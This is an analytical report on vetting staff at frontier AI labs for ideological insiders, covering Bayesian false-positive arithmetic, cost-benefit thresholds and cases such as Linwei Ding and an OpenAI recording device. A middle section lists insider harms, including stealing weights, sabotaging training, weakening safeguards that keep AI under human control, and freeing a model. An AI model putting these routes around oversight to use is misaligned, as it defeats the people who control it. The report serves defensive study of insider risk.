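Even a perfect check at hiring would miss people who change later. Bunn and Sagan report that in many cases outside the nuclear industry, employees showed no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they were hired. The nuclear industry has had such cases too. Leonid Smirnov worked for many years at a Russian nuclear site before stealing 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

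Beliefs can also become dangerous after hiring, sometimes because of a single event. In June 1984 the Indian government sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. That October two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards killed her. One of them, Beant Singh, was a longtime guard and her personal favorite. Whatever he believed when he took the job, screening him then could not have revealed how he would react to an attack that had not yet happened.

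Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because the move would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Bunn and Sagan consider her refusal a mistake. Moving the guards might well have saved her life, but it would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect because of his religion. Officials could have reduced this unfairness by limiting how close any armed guard could come to her alone, though two guards acting together could still have defeated that rule.

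Espionage research gives some idea of how often motives develop after hiring. In Herbig's data, disgruntlement was the sole or main motive of 15 percent of American offenders who began spying after 1990. As she defines it, disgruntlement usually comes from treatment at work, so it often develops on the job. Foreign intelligence services, or less often family or friends, recruited about 40 percent of the offenders from that period.

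It is harder to tell when ideological motives form. EASI Consult noted that it is unclear from studies of spies whether investigators knew of a person's foreign loyalties when they granted the clearance or learned of them afterwards. Herbig's figures show that birthplace is a poor guide to a person's loyalties. Thirteen of the 30 offenders after 1990 who acted at least partly from divided loyalties, to another country or a cause, were born in the United States.

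The share of spies found to be motivated by ideology also depends on which cases researchers count. In an earlier Herbig study, reported by The Washington Times (2008), 17 of 37 Americans who had spied since 1990, or 46 percent, acted mainly from ideology or foreign allegiance. In her 2017 study, which covered more cases and more kinds of offense, the share was 35 percent. Neither figure covers the period when Fuchs and Hall were at Los Alamos. According to War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach*, hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union between the 1930s and 1945 because they believed in Communism, and such spies later became rare. An institution's risk from ideological insiders may therefore depend heavily on which causes attract educated people at the time.

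### How strong the case for screening is

Supporters of screening can point out that many insiders showed warning signs. Hasan talked openly, Fuchs had been a party member, and colleagues had noticed signs in nearly all the computer saboteurs. In a more careful comparison, EASI Consult found that none of 1,084 sampled background investigations turned up a significant problem with allegiance, while 46 percent of the spies in Herbig's earlier study had shown loyalty to another country or cause. If investigators could have seen that loyalty, a serious check would have separated many spies from ordinary applicants.

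EASI Consult said that this gap suggests a real difference but does not prove one. Researchers learned about the spies' loyalties from criminal cases, after investigators had examined their lives for months or years. The 1,084 applicants had only a routine check, and some of them might also have looked disloyal if the FBI had read their letters and questioned their friends. A sample of that size can also miss rare problems. If one in 360 applicants had a significant allegiance problem, the sample would still have about a 5 percent chance of including none.

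Known cases are also a biased sample, because people who give signs are more likely to be caught. In Herbig's data, surveillance and tips made up nearly three-fifths of the known methods of detection for offenders who began after 1990, though she cautions that public accounts of how spies were caught are often vague or even doctored. Insiders who said nothing and made no mistakes are less likely to appear in any study, and Hall would probably be missing too if codebreakers had not read the Soviet messages. Signs are therefore probably less common among all insiders than among the known ones.

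These objections are weaker for checks on people who already have access. EASI Consult thought that repeating the allegiance check could have caught as many as 46 percent of the spies in Herbig's earlier study, because by then some of them were already acting against the country. Investigators would have been looking for evidence of a crime in progress, which is easier to recognize than a future intention. The 46 percent figure is an upper limit because it assumes investigators would have found everything that later came out. EASI Consult also warned that nobody knew how many loyal employees the same check would flag.

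Vetting may also deter dangerous people from applying. This could be the largest benefit of screening, but nobody can count the people who stayed away because of it. The best evidence of deterrence is that removals for drug use fell after the US nuclear forces began drug testing, but that effect depended on an accurate test. A calm believer who knows how little the tools reveal about belief has less reason to stay away. Vetting did not deter Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

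## Why most people flagged by a screen for rare insiders are innocent

Nobody knows how many loyal employees a repeated allegiance check would flag, but they would probably far outnumber the insiders it caught, because insiders are so rare.

### Bayes' rule

Three numbers determine how likely a flagged person is to be an insider. They are the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people the screen flags. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines them. In words, the chance that a flagged person is an insider equals the number of insiders flagged divided by the number of all people flagged. In symbols, where I means "insider" and F means "flagged":

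P(I | F) = P(F | I) × P(I) ÷ [P(F | I) × P(I) + P(F | not I) × P(not I)]

P(I) is the base rate, P(F | I) is the detection rate and P(F | not I) is the false positive rate. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) derives the same formula for medical screening, where the base rate is the share of patients with the disease.

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is an insider by the screen's detection rate divided by its false positive rate. If a screen catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, a flag multiplies those odds by 16. That is strong evidence, but insiders are so rare that a flagged person is still unlikely to be one. The 80 percent is the probability that an insider is flagged, P(F | I), which is easy to mistake for the probability that a flagged person is an insider, P(I | F).

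### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, to show the problem. Everyone takes a polygraph test. Officials can choose a "suspicious" threshold, which fails people on fairly weak signs of lying, or a "friendly" one, which fails them only on strong signs.

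| Result | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the suspicious threshold, the test catches most of the spies but flags about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches. At the friendly threshold it flags far fewer innocent people, but eight of the ten spies pass. Failing the test isn't good evidence of spying at either threshold. The council also assumed a more accurate test than it thought the polygraph could be in practice, so real results would probably be worse.

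Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a screen for something rare. The friendly test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but an official who passed everyone without testing them would be right about 99.9 percent of the time and would catch no spies.

When the police give the same test to suspects, the people who fail are much more likely to be guilty, because more of those tested are guilty. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the council calculates that between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. For each guilty person who fails, about 1,000 times as many innocent people fail when one person in 1,000 is guilty as when half are.

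Better tests help much less. In the National Research Council's *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, a test that scores 0.80 on an accuracy scale produces about three times as many false alarms per correct one as a test that scores 0.90, when both catch half the guilty. (On this scale 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Real programs seem to have preferred thresholds that flag few people. The Defense Department reported that in 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph examinations, 290 people, or 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. If one in 1,000 of those examined was a spy, the group included about nine spies. Even if all nine were among the 290, about 97 percent of the 290 were not spies.

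Zelicoff (2007), a critic of the polygraph, writes that the Department of Energy gave thousands of screening tests over six years and found no spies. The council thought most serious spies would pass a test with such a lenient threshold, so the lack of failed tests is weak evidence that the workforce is loyal.

### A hypothetical lab with two insiders

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom are ideological insiders. It screens everyone with a tool that catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless people. These numbers are hypothetical, and the detection rate is probably too high for people who hide their beliefs.

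On average, the screen flags 1.6 insiders and about 250 innocent people, so about 0.6 percent of the people flagged are insiders. It has a 64 percent chance of catching both insiders and a 4 percent chance of missing both. Passing is only mildly reassuring because the risk was already low. The chance that someone is an insider is 1 in 2,500 before the screen and about 1 in 12,000 after they pass.

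The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Version of the example | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6 | 250 | 0.6% |
| Screen catches every insider | 2 | 250 | 0.8% |
| False positive rate of 1% | 1.6 | 50 | 3.1% |
| 20 insiders on the staff | 16 | 249 | 6.0% |
| Only 100 people screened, insiders equally common | 0.03 | 5 | 0.6% |
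| Only 100 people screened, both insiders among them | 1.6 | 5 | 25% |

Catching every insider barely helps, because the screen would still flag more than a hundred innocent people for each insider. Lowering the false positive rate helps more, but the screen would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 3,100 for even half of its flags to be right.

Suppose the lab instead screens only the 100 people who can reach its model weights. This cuts the number of innocent people flagged from 250 to about five, which matters because each may face an investigation. But if insiders are no more common in that group, a flag is no more likely to be correct. In 2002, a commission on the FBI's security led by former FBI director William Webster claimed that testing only the people who posed the greatest risk would minimize the risk of false positives. The National Research Council replied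 that this would reduce the number of false positives, but not the chance that a truthful person fails the test or that a given failure is wrong.

A flag would be more likely to be correct if insiders were concentrated among the people with access. That is plausible if they seek out sensitive posts, but assuming it would be a mistake. If insiders are spread evenly, the chance that the group of 100 contains any is only about 4 percent.

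Software could produce any of these error rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on records from a simulated company with known insiders. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, both since overtaken by newer models, scored 0.80 on a common measure that combines the share of insiders found with the share of accusations that are right. But at the earlier stage of choosing whom to investigate, DeepSeek wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of normal cases and Llama 81.3 percent. At a lab of 5,000, DeepSeek's rate would mean flagging about 105 innocent people, and Llama's more than 4,000. A buyer who compared only the 0.80 scores would have thought the two models equally good, though simulated records may be a poor guide to a real lab.

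Many programs use a list of warning signs, and a manager might flag anyone who shows enough of them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models such systems. In its model, requiring more signs quickly reduces false alarms but eventually misses real insiders too. Suppose harmless employees show five signs on average and insiders show ten, with the usual random variation. A threshold of ten signs flags about 159 innocent people at the hypothetical lab and catches 54 percent of insiders. A threshold of 15 flags about one innocent person but catches only 8 percent of insiders. At any threshold, a calm believer who shows no more signs than a harmless colleague is no more likely to be flagged.

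### Why a second test helps less than it should

The lab could require people to fail two tests before it acts. If the second test is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the number of innocent people flagged falls from 250 to about 12. The share of flagged people who are insiders rises to about 9 percent, but the share of insiders detected falls to 64 percent because they must fail both tests.

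By Balayla's formula, if the lab flagged only people who failed all of four independent tests, 95 percent of those flagged would be insiders, but the lab would catch only 41 percent of its insiders. If it flagged anyone who failed either of two tests, it would catch 96 percent of its insiders but also flag 487 innocent people.

Two tests are independent if harmless people who fail the first are no more likely than other harmless people to fail the second. This is rarely true. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data on 1,299 people without bowel cancer who took the same screening test twice. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of them. The second flagged 63 of those 129 again, compared with about 11 expected if the results had been independent.

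Suppose, for illustration, that the lab's two tests were as closely related as these. About 126 innocent people would then fail both, instead of 12. The chance of catching an insider would rise somewhat, to about 72 percent, because an insider who failed one test would also tend to fail the other. But only about 1 percent of the people flagged would be insiders, hardly better than with one test.

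Errors in staff screening can depend on one another for several reasons. An employee who is awkward and argumentative may worry an interviewer, a manager and a psychologist for the same harmless reason. The eight people who named Steven Hatfill to the FBI may all have been reacting to the same boasts. Being suspected can also make an innocent person fail the next test. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph much as liars do when others believe they are guilty. It also warns that an examiner who sees a colleague's verdict first will probably agree with it more often, which makes the result look more reliable but less accurate in fact.

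The best remedy is to combine tests that measure different things. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that doctors can reasonably assume tests are independent only when they rely on different biology. By the same reasoning, a log showing that someone copied restricted files adds more to a worrying interview than a second interview would.

Requiring repeated evidence can also protect a malicious insider. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models a system that uses decoys, such as tempting files nobody needs for work, and flags an employee only after a second interaction. In one version, harmless employees never return to the decoy, so there are no false alarms. But the system catches malicious insiders only if they return, and a cautious one might not.

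### When extreme harm could justify many errors

The strongest argument for acting on weak flags is that one insider could do enormous damage. If a single person could help cause thousands of deaths, removing 250 innocent people from their posts might be justified, depending on how bad the harm is compared with a wrongful removal.

Let p be the chance that a flagged person is an insider, H the expected harm that removing a real insider would prevent, and C the harm done by removing an innocent person. On average, removing a flagged person prevents p × H of harm and causes (1 − p) × C. Removal prevents more harm than it causes only if H divided by C is greater than (1 − p) divided by p. At the hypothetical lab, where about 0.6 percent of flagged people are insiders, H must be more than about 156 times C.

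Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. In effect, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Suppose that a wrongful removal costs $1 million, counting lost work, a replacement and the damage to the person's career. Removing a flagged person is then worthwhile if a real insider would otherwise cause more than $156 million of harm on average. A disaster could easily exceed that. The National Research Council accepts the general point that a threshold that flags more people makes more sense when a missed insider could do more damage.

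But H is an average over everything a real insider might do, including nothing. If one insider in ten would ever attempt serious harm, and one attempt in ten would succeed, a successful attack would have to cause more than $15.6 billion of damage for removal to be worth its cost. Some imaginable attacks would cause that much, but whether removal is worthwhile now depends on guesses about how often insiders attempt harm and how often they succeed, which no screen measures.

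If H is large enough, the same argument also justifies removing people who passed the screen. Each of them still has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being an insider, so this happens when H is more than about 12,000 times C. The screen then makes no difference to the decision, and the lab has to decide whether anyone should have the access at all.

The harm also depends on which innocent people are removed. Removing one person may cost $1 million, but removing 250 at once would take away a twentieth of the staff, perhaps including people who prevent accidents or notice other dangers. The council counts the loss of essential staff as a threat to national security in its own right. The formula also leaves out whether it is fair for a few innocent people to bear the costs it adds up.

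The council notes that wrongly refusing an applicant usually does less harm than wrongly removing an employee, because an employee has built up skills and a life around the job. A lab could therefore reasonably be more suspicious when hiring. The difference is smaller for people with rare expertise. For example, the council says that refusing a nuclear physicist probably does more harm than refusing a baggage screener.

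### Inquiries, changes of duty and harm elsewhere

The calculation changes greatly if a flag leads to further inquiry instead of removal. The National Research Council recommended using a failed polygraph, if at all, only to start a detailed investigation and never as grounds for action against an employee.

Suppose an inquiry does a hundredth as much harm as a wrongful removal, identifies half of the insiders it examines and wrongly condemns 1 percent of the innocent people. The lab would investigate about 252 people, then remove 0.8 insiders and 2.5 innocent people on average. For the process to do more good than harm, removing an insider would have to prevent only about six times as much harm as a wrongful removal causes, rather than 156 times as much. However, the lab would catch only 40 percent of its insiders.

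This result depends on an accurate inquiry. In medicine, a biopsy can resolve an unclear scan, but the council found no follow-up test for spying known to be more accurate than the polygraph. It understood that the Energy Department's follow-up investigations almost always cleared people unless they had confessed. An investigator looking for a secret belief may have just as little evidence to find. If the inquiry identified only one insider in ten, the break-even figure would rise from six to about 31.

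Inquiries can also do more harm than they appear to. The Webster commission described how the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which effectively suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years, and devastated morale. An inquiry is a mild measure only if it ends quickly and the person can return to normal work.

Changing someone's duties may be better than removing them or investigating them at length. If moving a person away from the model weights has a tenth of the downside of removing them and prevents the same harm, the break-even figure falls from 156 for removal to about 16, or to 31 if the move prevents only half the harm. But the move could become a punishment if colleagues learn the reason for it.

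Removing someone may prevent less harm than it seems to, because they could join another lab or help an outside group. If they could still do half of the harm elsewhere, the break-even figure doubles to about 312. If they could do all of it, removal is never worthwhile on these grounds.

Wrongful removals could create new dangers. Most of the computer saboteurs in the study that Bunn and Sagan cite attacked after a setback at work. If one in 156 of the innocent people removed became as dangerous as a real insider, that would cancel out the whole benefit of the removals, even if they made every real insider harmless. That rate may be too pessimistic, since most people who lose a job harm nobody, but a lab still has good reason to treat flagged people well.

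### The numbers nobody has

All these results depend on three numbers that nobody knows for ideological insiders at AI labs. The base rate matters most. To estimate it for spies, the National Research Council suggested starting with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, adding estimates of how many others officials had caught but not reported and how many were never caught, and dividing by the number of people with access. The count of known spies is the only firm number in that calculation.

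The council also pointed out that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. At that rate, the hypothetical screen would flag about 6,250 innocent people for each spy it caught. The true rate could be several times higher and most people flagged would still be innocent.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for ideology either. Researchers have studied the polygraph for decades, but all 57 studies that the council used to estimate its accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. None measured whether a test could find a person who might act on a belief in the future. If a screen flags 5 percent of calm believers, the same rate as for harmless staff, a flagged person is no more likely than anyone else at the lab to be a calm believer. The lab would have to remove about 2,500 innocent people for each such insider, the same ratio as if it chose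 names at random.

Once a person has been removed, no one can find out how much harm they would have done. The council called the expected harm from an undetected spy the hardest estimate of all. Many of the 139 known spies were low-level staff who naively tried to sell a few secrets, and 38 percent of those caught since 1978 were caught on their first attempt, but a few others did enormous damage. Because the damage varied so much, the average is a poor estimate of what any one person would have done.

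For these reasons the council advised against basing polygraph policy on a single cost-benefit calculation. The break-even figure has the same weakness, since a lab can use it to justify almost any policy by assuming a large enough disaster. It is more useful for testing an argument. Anyone who wants to remove people because a screen flagged them should be able to explain how common they think insiders are, how often the screen finds them, and why removal would stop the harm.

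## What an ideological insider at an AI lab could do, and what is known of such staff

The harm a lab prevents by removing an insider depends on what that person could have done in their job. An engineer who maintains servers has different opportunities from a researcher who tests safeguards. The beliefs that might lead staff to betray a lab also differ, and some would justify opposite acts.

### Harms and the staff who could cause them

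An insider who copies a model's weights and passes them to a company, a government or a violent group gives the recipient a model that the lab can no longer monitor or switch off. Publishing the weights online is even harder to reverse, because nobody can recall every copy. Recipients still need enough computing power to run the model, which limits who can use the largest models.

An employee could sabotage a lab's work without stealing anything, by damaging a training run or causing a model to learn behavior that its developers did not intend. They could also weaken safeguards, such as the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, or misreport the results of safety tests. Honest mistakes can have the same effects, so a lab that finds a fault may not realize that someone caused it deliberately.

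Staff often use new models before the public does, sometimes with fewer restrictions. An insider could therefore use an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack or with developing a weapon, without taking anything out of the company. How much this would add to the person's own abilities depends on the model.

An insider can also pass on what they know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A lab can keep model weights on a few secured servers, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Specialists consulted for the study thought adversaries at every level of ability could feasibly obtain it through people. Some of those people would be employees who talk carelessly at a conference,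 and screening for bad intentions would not find them.

Labs divide their work differently, but the table shows who would typically have the access for each harm.

| Harm | Staff most likely to have the access |
|---|---|
| Copying or publishing weights | Engineers who run training and computing systems, and administrators who control accounts and storage |
| Sabotaging training | Researchers and engineers who prepare data or change training code |
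| Weakening safeguards | Staff who build, test or approve them |
| Misusing an unreleased model | Researchers, testers and others with early access |
| Passing on methods or plans | Most technical staff, managers and executives |

A lab that screened only the people with access to its weights would therefore leave out many who could do other kinds of harm. Screening everyone in the table would mean screening most of its staff, with the false positives that involves.

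### How AI models differ from pathogens and warheads

Guards can notice when a warhead is missing. Model weights are more like pathogens, because a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place. Copying a file is easier than growing a dangerous organism, but computers can record who opened or moved the file. An AI lab could therefore detect theft better than a biodefense laboratory, if it keeps good logs and someone checks them.

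Stolen software can be useful sooner than other stolen technology. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto points out that someone who steals chip designs still has to build the hardware, while a rival can quickly reuse code. AI secrets may also lose their value faster than something like a stolen anthrax strain, which will be as deadly in twenty years as it is now. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a model stolen today could soon be ordinary.

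The culture of AI also differs from that of nuclear weapons programs. A missile officer who said it might be good for nuclear weapons to end humanity would presumably lose certification at once. In AI, people argue publicly and under their own names about whether the technology will replace humanity, and a few welcome the idea. This gives an employer more statements to examine, but each is weaker evidence of danger because many harmless people take part in the same debates.

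### Beliefs that could lead staff to break trust

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its supporters argue that moral worth comes from capacities such as thought and feeling, whatever kind of being has them, so a world of AI systems with far more of these capacities than people have might be better than ours. Two objections are that nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything and that people alive today have not agreed to be replaced. A person can defend successionism in essays and lectures without harming anyone, and a successionist at a lab may see no need to break its rules, since the lab is already trying to build more capable AI. The concern is that a successionist employee could secretly weaken the safeguards that keep AI under human control.

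Other people believe that everyone should have access to model weights. They fear that a few companies will otherwise control a powerful technology, and they want independent researchers to be able to study it. Theodore Hall also feared a monopoly when he gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb. Opponents reply that users can strip the safeguards from a published model. A company may lawfully publish its own weights, and its staff may urge it to do so, but an employee who leaks them makes an irreversible decision for everyone else.

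Loyalty to a state or faction is a familiar motive for espionage. An employee may fear that other countries will dominate theirs if it falls behind in AI, or may trust one political movement with the technology more than they trust its rivals. They can act on these views lawfully by taking a job in their home country or lobbying for public investment. A disloyal employee might instead pass model weights and methods to the side they support, or secretly train a model to favor it.

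A fourth belief is that an AI system deserves to be free. If a system can suffer or has interests of its own, confining, altering or deleting it could be wrong. People who take this possibility seriously can study it and campaign for legal protections. An employee who was certain of it might copy the weights out of the lab to rescue the system, although whoever held the copy would then control the system. Nuclear and biological programs have no equivalent to this motive. A language model, unlike a warhead, can produce text that reads like a plea for help, and some staff work with such text every day.

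Finally, some people think advanced AI could kill everyone and that labs should stop building it. They can resign, protest or campaign for regulation. A few might conclude that sabotage is justified because even a short delay could save lives. But sabotage might put a less careful company in the lead, and it could damage the safety work the saboteur thinks is most urgent.

Someone who wants to stop AI development has little reason to publish model weights, because that would help others continue it, and someone who wants the weights to be public has little reason to damage them. A lab that looked for "extreme views about AI" in general would therefore group together people with opposite aims and learn little about which systems to protect from whom.

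### Michael Druggan and xAI

In July 2025 Michael Druggan, who worked at Elon Musk's xAI, said on X that he had lost his job over posts "relating to my stance on AI philosophy". According to TechIssuesToday, he supported what he called the "worthy successor" movement, a form of successionism. He argued that a future AI might have 10^100 times the moral significance of a human, and that it would then be extremely selfish of him to prevent it from existing, even if it threatened him or the people he loved. He replied "Selfish tbh" to a user who wrote that they would prefer their child to live.

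After losing his job, Druggan said he was not "anti-human" and did not want humanity to go extinct. He still thought creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "worth the risk".

Druggan's argument depends on a number that nobody has measured, as does a cost-benefit calculation that assumes an enormous disaster. But a bad argument for accepting a risk is very different from a plan to cause harm. TechIssuesToday reports no theft, sabotage or other harmful act by Druggan, and no threat of one. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, the posts show radicalization of opinion but not of action.

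The explanation for his departure comes from Druggan, and xAI may have seen it differently. Earlier, in February 2025, xAI engineer Benjamin De Kraker resigned after the company told him to delete a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 model against competitors or be fired. That post had nothing to do with extreme beliefs, and xAI may have been protecting its reputation in both cases rather than trying to identify dangerous staff.

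If xAI did consider Druggan a security risk, dismissing him did nothing about any colleague who held the same view and kept quiet.

### How common such beliefs are

When Druggan's posts spread, Reddit users said that 10 percent of AI researchers might accept human extinction if AI were superior. TechIssuesToday repeats the figure without naming a source survey. The users also named Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, as a promoter of "succession". Sutton's fame makes the idea more visible, but his support is little evidence of how many people share it.

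The best-known surveys of AI researchers cover their predictions about AI rather than what they would approve of. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* describes a survey in which machine learning researchers estimated how likely progress in their field was to lead to human extinction. AI Impacts reports that the median answer in 2023 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similar, and 10 percent for one version of the question. A researcher who gives a high estimate may be horrified by the prospect, and a successionist may give a low one because they think AI will never be capable enough to replace people.

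The surveys also leave out most of the people invited. In the survey that AI Impacts describes, nearly four-fifths of the researchers invited did not answer. The organizers offered payment and described the topic only as progress in the field, so that views on extinction would be less likely to affect who responded. That was sensible, but it cannot show what the nonrespondents think. The problem would be serious for a rare belief. If 1 percent of respondents approved of human replacement and no one else did, the share among everyone invited would be only 0.2 percent. If the belief were more common among nonrespondents, the share could be much higher than 1 percent.

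Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also covers what researchers fear, sorting their worries into categories such as misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. A survey useful for screening would have to ask lab staff whether they would accept human replacement and whether they would break their employer's rules to bring it about. Even an anonymous survey might not get honest answers to the second question.

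A lab would gain little from knowing about the belief alone. If the 10 percent figure held at the hypothetical lab with 5,000 staff, a perfect test for the belief would flag 500 people. If McCauley and Moskalenko's 99 percent estimate also held there, 495 of them would never act on it. The estimate may not fit AI staff, but the test would be of little use unless the true rate were very different.

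Fear of AI is an even less reliable warning sign of sabotage. At least half of the respondents in 2023 gave extinction or a similar outcome a 5 percent chance or more, so a lab that treated this fear as grounds for suspicion would suspect much of its own profession.

### Known thefts and secret recordings

The best-documented theft by an employee of an AI company is by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The department does not list model weights among the stolen material.

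While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. This suggests he wanted money and success. But he also praised China's AI policies to investors, and in late 2023 he applied to a government program for skilled workers, writing that he planned to help China match the computing power available abroad. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the act will benefit a foreign government.

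Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions that August because the evidence of Ding's intentions was too weak, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His ruling, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended while uploading the files. Ding applied to the Chinese program months later, and applicants for government support have good reason to sound patriotic.

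The theft convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

Prosecutors had Ding's files, business plans and applications, and still could not prove that he meant to help China's government. A screening official would usually have far less evidence. Ding's conduct could have exposed him earlier, since he had undisclosed roles at two companies and was moving large amounts of confidential material. According to Mint, prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China. A check when Google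 hired him in 2019 could not have revealed any of this.

The second case has not yet gone to trial. OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, its staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty. AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired him but said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

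Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. They also say he sought internal information about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a state-backed AI company. His lawyers instead describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting.

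In November prosecutors said they had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. They also said his computer held trade-secret material, but that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had stolen trade secrets, committed espionage or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on bail, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* gives January 20 as the trial date, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

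Even if the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, Alfozan could have made them out of curiosity, to improve his job prospects or out of loyalty to his country. Contact with Saudi officials does not establish his motive, because an engineer from a small professional community may know many of them for ordinary reasons. Antena 3 reports that a routine check of the room revealed the device, so OpenAI did not need to know his motive to find it.

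As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of someone at a frontier AI lab stealing weights, sabotaging a model or misusing one for a proven ideological reason. This finding is tentative, since a case could have received little coverage. OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* describes no attempt by them to cause harm.

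Labs also have reasons to keep betrayals quiet, and may mistake sabotage for a technical fault. Even a complete record would leave the true rate of attacks uncertain. If frontier labs had accumulated 20,000 person-years of work without an ideological attack, a standard statistical rule would still allow a rate as high as about one per 6,700 person-years, or three every four years at a lab with 5,000 staff.

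## Vetting at frontier AI labs and the law that limits it

Frontier labs have to decide how closely to vet their staff without knowing whether they employ any ideological insiders. They disclose much less about their vetting than the nuclear and biodefense programs, whose rules are public. Most of what outsiders know comes from company statements, job advertisements and press leaks, and most of it concerns foreign spies.

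### What the labs do now

Large US employers commonly pay an outside firm to check a new employee's criminal record, education and past jobs. Frontier labs presumably do the same, but it is unclear what additional checks, if any, they run on people with access to model weights.

More is public about training. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes sessions in which OpenAI warned employees that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. In one scenario, a spy keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child, befriends an OpenAI employee and asks about work. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

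Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs also recruit people who used to catch spies for the government. According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024. Anthropic put a former deputy director of the CIA on an advisory council in 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a senior investigator with counterintelligence skills.

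These measures are best suited to cases where someone is trying to recruit an employee. An employee who decides alone that model weights should be public has no handler for investigators to find, and warnings about friendly strangers would not help colleagues recognize that employee.

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. But five people familiar with the company told reporters that employees had been warning its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said anyone who could open OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. One person said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

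Anthropic reportedly did not claim that the security standard it adopted in 2025 would stop sophisticated insiders, and it is unclear whether its current safeguards would. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an independent blog post, estimates that frontier labs can disrupt criminal gangs and insider threats but not attackers with the resources of a government. That is one outsider's judgment, and a lab could be much better at stopping a careless thief than a patient engineer who knows its systems.

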